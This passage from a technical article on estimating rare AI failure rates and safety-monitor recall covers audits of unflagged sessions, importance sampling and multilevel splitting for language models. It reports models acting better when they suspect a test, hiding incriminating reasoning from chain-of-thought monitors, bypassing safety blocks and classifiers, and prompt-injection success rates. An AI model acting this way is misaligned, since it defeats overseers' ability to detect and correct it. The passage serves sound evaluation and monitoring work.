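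Apollo nevertheless declined to treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo had only three days for testing, and 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed, included reasoning that Astra might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, running the same test more times will not correct the estimate.

For other zeros in the card, the text doesn't give the number of trials. In one test, OpenAI checked whether the agent tried to get around a block just after a second model had stopped an action as unsafe. Sol did so in 5% of rollouts and Astra never did. Without the number of rollouts, a reader can't calculate an upper limit on Astra's rate. Zero in 100 rollouts would leave a rate of 3% possible, and zero in 10,000 would leave 0.03% possible.

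A test may also report 0.0% because its sample missed a rare failure. In OpenAI's tests of office tasks, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, and in 0.3% of runs with that policy. The policy seems unlikely to have caused the disruptions. More plausibly, they are rare in both settings and appeared in only one by chance.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added warnings about the card's zero results. One warning concerns a test in which agents could cheat on hard hacking problems by attacking a planted service. Astra never did this, but OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult tasks, so it provides limited evidence about other cases.

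Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which attackers had 10 attempts in each of 129 browser environments to make the model follow instructions hidden in web content. With the strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt.

That is too optimistic, because attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. In Anthropic's tests without the safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded with the model's extended reasoning on. If those successes had been spread at random, about 40 environments would have had at least one, but only 11 did. It is therefore safer to count environments. No attempt succeeded in any of the 129 environments with the safeguards on, which gives a limit of 2.3% on the share of similar environments that an attacker could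 break in ten attempts. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had one success in 1,290 attempts with the same safeguards, but a difference of one success is no evidence that either model is safer.

### Why flagged cases cannot give recall

Checking only the cases that the monitor flags gives a good estimate of precision but no estimate of recall. In the running example, reviewers confirm 80 failures a week among the flagged sessions. They would see the same flagged sessions whether the monitor missed 20 other failures a week, which would make its recall 80%, or 720, which would make its recall 10%.

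Trends have the same problem, because if confirmed failures fall from 80 a week to 40, the system may have improved or the monitor may have got worse. OpenAI's tests give some reason to worry about this with Astra. OpenAI judged misaligned behaviour in the Codex simulation from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In other tests, it found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor's recall were 80% on Sol and 40% on Astra, it would catch half as many failures on Astra even if both models failed equally often.

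Those recall figures are illustrative, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better. It also says that many highly destructive actions would be visible to a monitor without access to any reasoning. But the flag counts alone don't show whether Astra behaves better or conceals bad behaviour better.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use found Claude Opus 5 trying to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and no overtly malicious actions. These results cover only what the monitoring detected, so estimating how often each behaviour occurred would also require the monitor's recall and, where it found no cases, the number of completions it checked.

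### Auditing the unflagged sessions

The only direct remedy is to have someone check sessions that the monitor did not flag. In the running example, a random audit of 10,000 such sessions would find 0.02 failures on average, so it would almost always find none.

An audit can do better by using the monitor's score. A reasonable monitor should give many of its missed failures scores just below the threshold. Suppose that 15 of the week's 20 misses are among the 100,000 highest-scored unflagged sessions, and the other 5 are scattered through the remaining 9.8 million. Reviewers check 20,000 sessions from the upper band and 10,000 from the lower one, and get a typical result:

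| Score band | Sessions | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 100,000 | all | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 20,000 | 3 | 15 | about 39 |
| All lower scores | 9.8 million | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | about 2,900 |

To estimate the number of failures in each band, multiply the number found by the number of sessions in the band and divide by the number of sessions reviewed. The estimates add up to 95 failures, of which the monitor flagged 80, so estimated recall is 84%, close to the true 80%.

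If reviewers audit 10,000 sessions from the lowest band and find no failures, they can rule out failure rates above 3 in 10,000, but the band's 9.8 million sessions could still contain about 2,900 failures. With that many, the monitor's recall would be under 3%. To rule out even 20 failures in the band, reviewers would need to audit nearly 1.4 million sessions and find none.

Even if failures are no more common among the 9.8 million lowest-scored sessions than in the upper band, just below the threshold, that band's estimated rate would still allow up to 1,470 failures among them. Failures could also be more common there, because a monitor may give a very low score to a kind of failure that it doesn't recognise.

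The best way to divide the reviews depends on what the audit is for. If engineers want examples of missed failures, the best place to look is just below the threshold, where each review is about 300 times as likely to find one. If they want to estimate how many failures were missed, the error is smallest when each band's share of the reviews is proportional to √(sessions × failures) in that band. In the example, this puts about 85% of the reviews in the lowest band, though most of them will find nothing.

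With the original split of 30,000 reviews, the standard error of the estimated number of missed failures is about 71. The best split reduces it to about 47, which is still more than twice the true number.

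## Sampling where failures are common and correcting with weights

In the audit above, reviewers sampled the two unflagged score bands at different rates, then scaled up the number of failures found in each band to account for its sampling rate. Importance sampling applies the same idea to the rollouts themselves. The tester draws rollouts from a test distribution in which failures are common and gives each one a weight that corrects for the oversampling. A thousand of these draws can give as precise an estimate as millions of ordinary ones, provided that the test distribution covers every important kind of failure.

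### The procedure

1. Choose a test distribution in which failures are common. In a driving simulator, it may have more sensor noise than real roads do. For a chatbot, it may be the output of a less safe variant of the model.
2. Draw n rollouts from it.
3. Have the judge label each rollout, with B = 1 for a failure and B = 0 otherwise.
4. Calculate each rollout's importance weight, w = p ÷ q, where p is its probability under the operating distribution and q is its probability under the test distribution.
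5. Multiply each weight by its label and average over all n rollouts, including the safe ones:

estimated failure rate = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ) ÷ n

Suppose that failures occur in 1 in 100,000 rollouts in operation, and that the test distribution makes each of them 10,000 times as likely. Failures then make up a tenth of the draws, and each has a weight of 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 draws contains about 100 failures, whose weights add up to about 0.01. Dividing that sum by 1,000 gives an estimate of the failure rate in operation, about 1 in 100,000. The tester doesn't need to know this rate in advance, because each weight depends only on how likely that rollout is under the two distributions.

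The estimate is right on average because the test distribution cancels out. Writing x for a rollout, the average of w × B over draws from the test distribution is

sum over x of q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × B(x) = sum over x of p(x) × B(x) = failure rate

Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. The cancellation requires q(x) to be above zero for every failure that can occur in operation. If the test distribution cannot produce some failure, that failure drops out of the sum and the estimate is too low on average. Even an unbiased estimator is right only on average over many repetitions of the test, so the estimate from a single test can be badly wrong.

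### How much a weighted sample is worth

The precision of the estimate depends on how common failures are in the test and how much their weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two. In the terms used here, it is

relative error = √([1 − r + D] ÷ [r × n])

where r is the share of failures among the test draws, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average weight. In the example above, r is 0.1 and D is 0, so 1,000 draws give a relative error of 9.5%. Random sampling would need about 11 million rollouts for the same precision. If the weights varied enough to make D equal to 9, the relative error would be 31%.

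The ideal test distribution would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in operation. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single draw would give that rate exactly. But a tester would have to know the failure rate already to build this distribution, so in practice testers look for one that makes all failures more likely by roughly the same factor.

To check for uneven weights, they calculate the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

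effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For estimating a failure rate, the effective sample size is most useful when computed from the failures alone. A hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4, because one rollout contributes half of the estimate.

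### From failure rate to miss rate

The same draws can measure a monitor's miss rate. If the tester counts only the failures that the monitor didn't flag, the estimator gives the missed-failure rate. Dividing this by the estimated failure rate gives

estimated miss rate = summed weights of missed failures ÷ summed weights of all failures

This formula follows from the estimator above. The studies in the rest of this section estimate failure rates and do not use it to test monitors. The ratio has a small bias that shrinks as the number of failures grows. If all the weights are wrong by the same factor, the error cancels.

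The effect of weighting is clearest when some failures are harder to catch than others. Take the earlier monitor that flags 95% of crude failures and 35% of subtle ones, and suppose that the system fails once in 100,000 rollouts. The tester's distribution makes both types more common, but favours the crude ones. A typical test with 1,000 draws might give these results:

| | Crude failures | Subtle failures |
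|---|---|---|
| Rate in operation | 7.5 in a million | 2.5 in a million |
| Share of test draws | 30% | 2% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.000025 | 0.000125 |
| Failures found | 300 | 20 |
| Failures the monitor missed | 15 | 13 |
| Summed weights of all failures | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Summed weights of missed failures | 0.000375 | 0.001625 |

Without weights, there are 28 misses among 320 failures, a miss rate of about 9%. The correct miss rate, calculated with weights, is 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 20%. The missed-failure rate is 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 500,000.

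The standard error of the estimated miss rate m is approximately

√(sum over failures of w² × (z − m)²) ÷ (sum of w over failures)

where z is 1 for a missed failure and 0 for a flagged one. Here it comes to 3.8 percentage points. The 320 failures have an effective sample size of 200, which would suggest only 2.8 points, but most of the missed weight comes from 13 subtle failures. To match this precision by random sampling, a tester would have to run about 11 million rollouts.

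### Calculating the weights for text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The tester weights an answer from a less safe variant by dividing its probability under the target model by its probability under the variant. To get the probability under the target model, the tester runs the existing answer through that model, which doesn't have to generate any text.

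Prompts drawn from the operating distribution need no correction. If the tester also oversamples risky prompts, the weight needs a second factor. For example, a category that makes up 0.3% of real sessions and 30% of test sessions gets a factor of 0.01.

Small differences between the models accumulate over long answers. If the target gives every token 1.05 times the probability that the variant does, a 100-token answer has a weight of about 130. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* explains that when a model reasons before it answers, the weight must also cover the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer. In a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights for each of the model's turns. A simulated user supplies the other turns, so the estimated failure rate applies to real users only to the extent that the simulated user resembles them.

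If a monitor reads the model's internal signals, the tester should have it score the signals that the target model produces when it processes the variant's text. The variant's own signals differ from the target's, partly because of whatever made the variant less safe. A monitor that scored them might flag a failure that it would miss in the target, or miss one that it would flag. The pass that computes the target's token probabilities also produces the target's signals, so this takes little extra compute.

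All of this requires access to the target model, which a developer has. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers usually can't calculate the weights.

### One judging error can swamp the estimate

Even with importance sampling, a judge can wrongly label safe rollouts as failures, and in a small test a single such error can greatly change the estimates. In the table's example, 680 of the 1,000 draws were safe. Nearly all rollouts in operation are safe, compared with 68% in the test, so the safe draws have an average weight of about 1.5. If the judge mislabels one draw of that weight as a failure, the estimated failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 700. If the monitor correctly left that draw unflagged, the estimated miss rate rises from 20% to over 99%.

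An error like this is easy to spot because its weight is about 60,000 times that of a crude failure, so a person should re-read the failures with the highest weights. The tester must not discard them automatically, because a real failure can also have a weight near 1 if it belongs to a type that the test distribution does not make more common.

### When the test distribution misses a type of failure

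Suppose a system has two types of failure. In operation, type A occurs in 1 of every million rollouts and type B in 10 of every million, so the total failure rate is 11 in a million. The test distribution raises type A to 10% of draws but leaves type B at its original rate.

In 1,000 draws, the tester finds about 100 failures of type A, each with a weight of 0.00001. About 99% of such tests contain no failure of type B, and their estimate is roughly 1 in a million, 11 times too low. The 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. The effective sample size looks perfect because all 100 failures have equal weights.

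In the other 1% of tests, a failure of type B appears. Its weight is 1, so it adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimate and makes it about 91 times too high. Across all possible tests, the large overestimates balance the small underestimates, so the estimator is still unbiased. But a tester who runs one test will almost certainly get the low figure.

A monitor's measured recall can be even more misleading. If the monitor flags 95% of type A failures and none of type B, the usual test gives a recall of about 95%. Its true recall is under 9%, because type B accounts for ten of every eleven failures.

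Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can remain high even when the sample is missing an important type of failure. Testers calculate this statistic only from the weights of the cases they sampled.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports a case of this in a simulation of a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The controller fails if the pendulum tips more than 45 degrees to either side. One of the methods compared, a version of the cross-entropy method, adjusts the distribution of pushes in rounds to make failures more likely, but uses the same distribution at every moment. It converged on pushes in one direction only, so it found falls to one side and missed falls to the other. Over ten trials, its estimates were 54% too low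 on average, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points.

Random sampling with the same number of simulations gave estimates that were 39% too low on average, but with a standard deviation of 99 points. A tester who judged the two methods by their spread would have trusted the cross-entropy estimates far more, although they were consistently wrong.

Delecki and colleagues' own method lets the distribution of pushes depend on the system's current state. It tends to push the pendulum the way it is already leaning, so it produces falls to both sides. A run's weight is the product, over all time steps, of each push's real-world probability density divided by its density in the test. Everything else in the simulation follows the same rules under both distributions, so its probabilities cancel out of the weight.

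They tested the method on three other simulated systems: a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, and one that stops an F-16 from flying into the ground. Each trial used 50,000 simulations. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true failure rate.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
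|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The state-dependent method was the most accurate on all four systems. The "true" rates came from 10 million random simulations, which would contain only about 200 pendulum failures, so the "true" pendulum rate has a relative error of about 7%. The comparison therefore could not have shown a much better result for the pendulum.

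### Looking for uncovered failures

No calculation on the test draws alone can prove that they include every type of failure. One way to look for gaps is to collect known failures from incident reports or manual testing and calculate their weights under the chosen test distribution. In the two-type example, a known failure of type B would have a weight 100,000 times that of a typical type A failure, which would show that the test distribution undersamples type B. This check works only for types of failure that somebody has already seen.

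A second precaution is to mix some ordinary draws into the test. If a tenth of the draws come from the operating distribution and the tester calculates each weight from the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 10. This limits the damage when a test distribution makes a type of failure even rarer than it is in operation. Without mixing, if type B occurred in one in a billion test draws, each occurrence would have a weight of 10,000. But mixing doesn't make type B common, so a test with 1,000 draws would still almost certainly miss it.

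A separate direct test can bound how much the weighted estimate has missed, because the test's upper limit covers every type of failure. In the two-type example, 300,000 ordinary rollouts would have about a 96% chance of including at least one failure, which would expose the problem.

### How well it works on language models

Researchers can check a rare-event estimate only when they know the true probability. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the approach on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They looked at rare inputs. The model always gave its most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined whether a particular token appeared. They built random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code or English words, and asked how often these would make the model produce a chosen token.

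They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers. For each model and kind of prompt, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two versions of importance sampling gave the best results, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations or output scores. One version, which did better on the smaller models, changes the probability of the tokens at each position in the prompt separately. The other, which did better on the larger models, takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

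The results are weaker evidence about the accuracy of a raw estimate. Many estimates were zero, and the scoring rule doesn't work with zeros, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Someone testing a real system wouldn't have those probabilities. The reference values were also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

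Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for harmful inputs can supply a test distribution, as long as the tester can calculate the weights. They also describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input, where importance sampling fails because nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output. The probability of that output is still easy to work out by treating the hash as random. Their experiments used only single-token outputs and prompts whose tokens were independent of one another, which are much simpler than conversations or agent sessions.

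*Estimating Tail Risks* covers the other source of rarity, which is outputs that a model seldom gives to a fixed request. The researchers took 1,000 samples per request from a less safe variant of each of five models, and compared the weighted estimates with estimates from 10,000 direct samples of the model itself. This method, called importance sampling, matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

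A variant that gives harmful answers more often supplies more failures, but its text may differ so much from the target's that the weights become uneven. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose one variant for each model, then applied it to all the requests. For all five models, the chosen variant gave smaller errors than the alternatives they tried.

They also measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in response to harmless but leading questions, using 20 questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer behaviour.

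These comparisons are weakest where harmful answers are rarest. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 probability of producing a harmful answer, its reference sample would contain one on average. The researchers also left out requests whose reference sample contained no harmful answers. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would have about a 10% chance of being included, and its reference value would then be at least ten times too high. So the study gives good evidence for probabilities of around 1 in 1,000 and much less for those below 1 in 10,000.

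Some of its published estimates are far below that. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for a model called Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for a reworded version. The first figure means that Phi-4 itself would almost never write the harmful answers found with the model variant. It doesn't rule out a different kind of harmful answer that the variant seldom produced, and no direct test could check a probability that small.

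Yang and colleagues solved the reference problem by studying events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely. In the simplest, a chosen token appears somewhere in the model's continuation of "Once upon a time". At each step, the model assigns a probability to the chosen token coming next. They added up these probabilities over ordinary rollouts, stopping in each rollout once the token appeared, and could measure even very rare events accurately this way. For the rarest events on GPT-2 Small, with 50-token continuations, the reference values had a relative error of 0.74%.

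Their method, iterative unalignment, trains a separate variant model for each event. During training, it tracks the effective sample size and keeps the variant closer to the original model if the weights become too uneven. After training, it computes the estimate from fresh samples. Yang and colleagues tested it on 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion.

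The trained variant estimated the probabilities of events in 50-token continuations from GPT-2 Small, where each event had a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. It needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of trials, while random sampling needed about 92 million. Training the variant took another 38,400 samples per event, plus the computation to update it. Even including training, the method used about 950 times less computation than random sampling.

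Training takes so much computing time that the method is a poor choice for more common events. For one event with a probability of about 1 in 400, it needed one-twelfth as many samples as random sampling but about 60 times as much computing time in total. In that group of events, where three words had to appear in a fixed order, the method began to save computing time when the probability fell to somewhere between 3 and 10 in 100,000. It could therefore be worthwhile for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, if it works as well on real failures.

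There are reasons to expect that it will not. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest saving in samples fell from about 2,100-fold to about 200-fold, and harmful answers can take many more forms than that. The method also needs a score to guide its training, and if the score misses one form of the failure, the rest of the procedure can't be relied on to recover it. Finally, a program can detect the test events without error, whereas most harmful answers require a judge to identify them.

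A factor of ten is also a loose standard for a monitor test. With only 128 samples after training, Yang and colleagues' estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value in 95% of trials. A safety team could use such an estimate to distinguish one failure a week from a thousand, but not to check whether a new version had halved the failure rate.

### Settling for a safe upper bound

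A tester who can't be sure of covering every failure can deliberately overestimate the failure rate. In the Stanford lecture *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) explains how this works for simulated machines. He first describes Deep IS, which trains a neural network to predict which conditions lead to failure and uses the predictions to choose the test distribution. Deep IS needed 4.1 times fewer samples in experiments on driving scenarios, but its estimate can be too low if the network overlooks part of the failure region.

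A second method, Deep-PrAE, deliberately makes the predicted failure region too large. The tester uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that conditions fall in the enlarged region. If that region contains every failure, its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. For example, if the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the region's probability is 5 in 100,000, the tester reports "at most 5 in 100,000", subject to sampling error.

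The tester can enlarge the region in two ways. One is to gradually change the network's cut-off so that it counts more conditions as failures. The other is to assume that more extreme conditions are never safer than milder ones. If a case is safe, all milder cases must then be safe too, so the remaining conditions must include all the failures.

An upper bound on the failure rate is also an upper bound on the missed-failure rate, since a monitor can't miss more failures than occur, but it gives no information about the monitor's recall. Arief notes that the bound becomes loose when there are many variables, and that it can be hard to guarantee that the enlarged region contains every failure. Both problems are severe for text, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens, and those outputs have no obvious order from mild to extreme.

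## Reaching a rare failure in stages

Importance sampling requires finding a test distribution in which failures are common. Multilevel splitting instead starts from the operating distribution and works towards the failure in stages. It first collects cases that come a little closer to failure than usual, then uses them to find cases that come closer still. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which applies the method to a different problem, credits the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

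### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

Take a simulated car that hits a pedestrian in one drive in a million. The tester needs a score that orders drives by their closeness to failure, and the closest distance between car and pedestrian will do. A car that hits the pedestrian must first have come within 6 metres, then within 4 metres, and so on, so the collision probability is a product:

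P(collision) = P(within 6 m) × P(within 4 m, given within 6 m) × … × P(collision, given within 0.5 m)

If each of the six factors is one in ten, the product is one in a million. The procedure estimates the factors one at a time:

1. Draw 1,000 drives from the operating distribution, run them and score them.
2. Keep the 100 that came closest. The distance that separates them from the other 900 becomes the first threshold.
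3. From each survivor, make nine new drives in a chain of small random changes, for example to the sensor noise or to the moment when the pedestrian steps out. If a changed drive falls outside the threshold, put a second copy of the previous drive in its place.
4. The 100 survivors and 900 new drives form the next set of 1,000. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the set are collisions, then multiply the shares.

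| Level | Closest distance | Share of the set that reaches it | Probability so far | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 900 |
| 3 | 2.5 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 |
| 4 | 1.5 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 900 |
| 5 | 0.5 m | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 900 |
| 6 | collision | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 900 |

That is 5,500 runs in total. The same number of random drives would have a 99.5% chance of containing no collision.

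The changes in step 3 are essential because if the tester only copied the survivors, no drive could come closer than the best of the original 1,000. The tester must also account for how likely each drive is in operation, so if a change makes a drive half as likely, the tester accepts it only half of the time. Without this rule, the set would drift towards conditions that almost never occur on real roads.

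In this version, the thresholds come from the data. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a simpler version in which the tester sets them in advance.

If all the drives in each set were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of √(6 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 23%. Random sampling would need about 18.5 million drives to match that. But drives made from the same survivor resemble each other. If this tripled the variance at every level after the first, the relative error would be 38%, which random sampling could match with about 7 million drives. The simplest way to find the real error is to repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the results.

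### When the score leads the wrong way

Suppose nearly all the close passes at the first level happen because a pedestrian steps out late, and the car always stops in time for them. Glare causes all the collisions but only 1 in 100 of the close passes. The first 1,000 drives contain one glare case on average, and 37% of tests contain none. If small changes can't turn a late pedestrian into glare, the tests without a glare case get closer and closer to a collision without reaching one. A test that happens to start with three glare cases gives an estimate about three times too high. As with importance sampling, a single test can be far off even though the method is right on average.

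A score that measures a proxy for the failure can do more damage. If a tester looks for dangerous advice using a score for rude language, the test discards polite answers with dangerous instructions at the first level. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem, because every run discards the same kind of answer.

### Splitting inside a language model

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2019) was an early use of splitting on neural networks. It tested the robustness of image classifiers, meaning whether they keep the right label when an image changes slightly. The method moved through possible images in small random steps. This suits images because a tester can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount.

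Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid the problem by splitting on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They use Wu and Hilton's test, with the same three small models and target tokens that the models produce between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Just before the model picks its next token, its state is a list of 512 numbers, which a tester can change by any amount. The score is the target token's output score minus the highest output score of any other token, so the model produces the target when the difference rises above zero.

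Making small changes to the activations also requires a rule for which activations are likely. Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution to activations recorded on ordinary prompts. The method biases each proposed change towards activations that are more typical under this distribution, and rejects any change that falls below the current threshold.

They compared the results with Wu and Hilton's methods, this time without adjusting the estimates to known probabilities. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. It divides each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which they are not. Splitting came closest to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

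All the estimators had large errors. The standard deviation of the errors between tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten across the estimators, or from a factor of 4 to a factor of more than 1,000.

Splitting would be unbiased if the fitted distribution were exact. Parulekar and Liu rescale the 512 numbers and treat them as independent, so their version can misjudge how often several take extreme values together. They traced some severe underestimates to this mismatch in the tails and found that longer chains of changes were not the main remedy. The search can also reach activations that no real prompt would produce.

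### Why the best estimator depends on the cost of an error

To compare estimators, Parulekar and Liu needed a penalty for wrong probabilities. Squared error in the logarithm is infinite for an estimate of zero, and so is the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. Their replacement is

penalty = q^(α − 2) × ∫ from q to p of (t − q) ÷ (t + ε)^α dt

where q is the true probability and p is the estimate. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. A larger α makes underestimates costlier than overestimates. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about equally whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The rule is also proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting an honest best estimate.

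Consider two imaginary estimators. Estimator A is ten times too high for every event. Estimator B is exactly right for two events in three and ten times too low for the third. With ε close to zero, the average penalties are:

| | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| One estimate ten times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| Estimator A | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| Estimator B | 0.99 | 2.23 |

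B is clearly better when overestimates and underestimates are equally bad. A is never right, but it becomes the better choice once underestimates are nearly five times as bad as overestimates.

The same thing happened with the real estimators. At α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it overestimated and so avoided the heavier penalty.

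A safety team might therefore prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate the missed-failure rate, since that error is cautious. But if the team divides the missed-failure rate by the failure rate to get the miss rate, overestimating the failure rate makes the monitor look better than it is. For example, if the missed-failure rate is correct but the estimated failure rate is twice the true value, the calculated miss rate will be half the true value.

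### Splitting through prompts and answers alone

An outside tester usually can't see activations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found another way to make small changes to text. They draw 200 random numbers and use a small public model's vocabulary to convert them into a 40-token prompt. A slight change to the numbers changes some of the tokens. The target model only has to answer the prompt.

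They looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and, separately, for answers that repeat themselves endlessly. Both have natural scores. The settings were the same as in the worked example, with sets of 1,000 and levels of one in ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1 prompt in 3,000, which took 3,700 evaluations to estimate. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer. GPT-5.4 reached that length on 1.3% of prompts, and estimating this took 1,900 evaluations.

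In four settings with open models, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues don't claim the method is accurate for probabilities much lower than those they checked. They also warn that the rates don't apply to real use, because their prompts are strings of tokens that few users would type. Swapping the small model that supplies the vocabulary changed some rates by up to two orders of magnitude.

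### Moving effort to promising partial answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a tester can also intervene before the answer is finished. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physical simulation. The original model still writes every token, but at regular checkpoints the method copies partial answers that look likely to end in failure and drops some of the others.

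Suppose a tester starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001. At the first checkpoint, 980 look harmless and 20 look promising, meaning they may become failures. The method resizes each group to 500 answers but keeps the group's total weight the same. Each harmless answer now has a weight of 0.98/500, or 0.00196, and each promising answer has a weight of 0.02/500, or 0.00004. If 50 of the promising answers end as failures and no others do, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.00004, or 0.2%.

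The estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers, because each group keeps its total weight. Failures that begin in the harmless group still count, so the method is safer than discarding all low-scoring answers. But a bad grouping makes the estimate noisier.

Liu and colleagues measured how much noisier on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts from a given opening. Each run used 14,336 samples. The gain is the number of direct samples that would give the same precision as one sample from the method:

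| How the method grouped partial stories | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|
| Internal signals first, toxicity score later | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

Using the toxicity score alone worked worse than direct sampling because the score measures how toxic the story already is, and a story's first few words seldom show whether it will become toxic. The model's internal signals were a better guide early in the story.

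Even the best gain is modest. A single run's estimate had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability being estimated. The paper also reports how far each method's average fell from a direct estimate, but the direct estimate is based on only about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by more than a quarter. A difference of a few percentage points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate.

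Both rival methods did worse than direct sampling here, by the same calculation from their published spreads. The gain was about 0.5 for the method in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to steer partial answers towards the target, and about 0.6 for the importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks*. That importance sampling had clearly beaten direct sampling in the tests in *Estimating Tail Risks*, so gains on one task may not carry over to another.

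The researchers also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. For requests about disinformation and harassment, where 2.6% and 3.8% of answers were harmful, results varied across the five runs about as much as they would with direct sampling, or more. For a request about illegal goods, where the rate was 0.25%, they varied less than half as much as with direct sampling. Five runs are too few to measure this variation well, but the pattern makes sense because sampling in stages has little advantage when failures are common.

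Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. After collecting toxic stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off and re-used the same samples. At the lowest cut-off, the estimates from the two competing methods were about 60% too low, because those methods had steered the model towards the original event. Estimates from the weighted ensemble versions that used internal signals were within about 2% of the direct estimate.

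### Rewriting whole outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, presented at the ICML conference, start from a complete output and keep revising it. At each step, they cut the text at some point and let the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version so that, over many steps, an output x appears with probability

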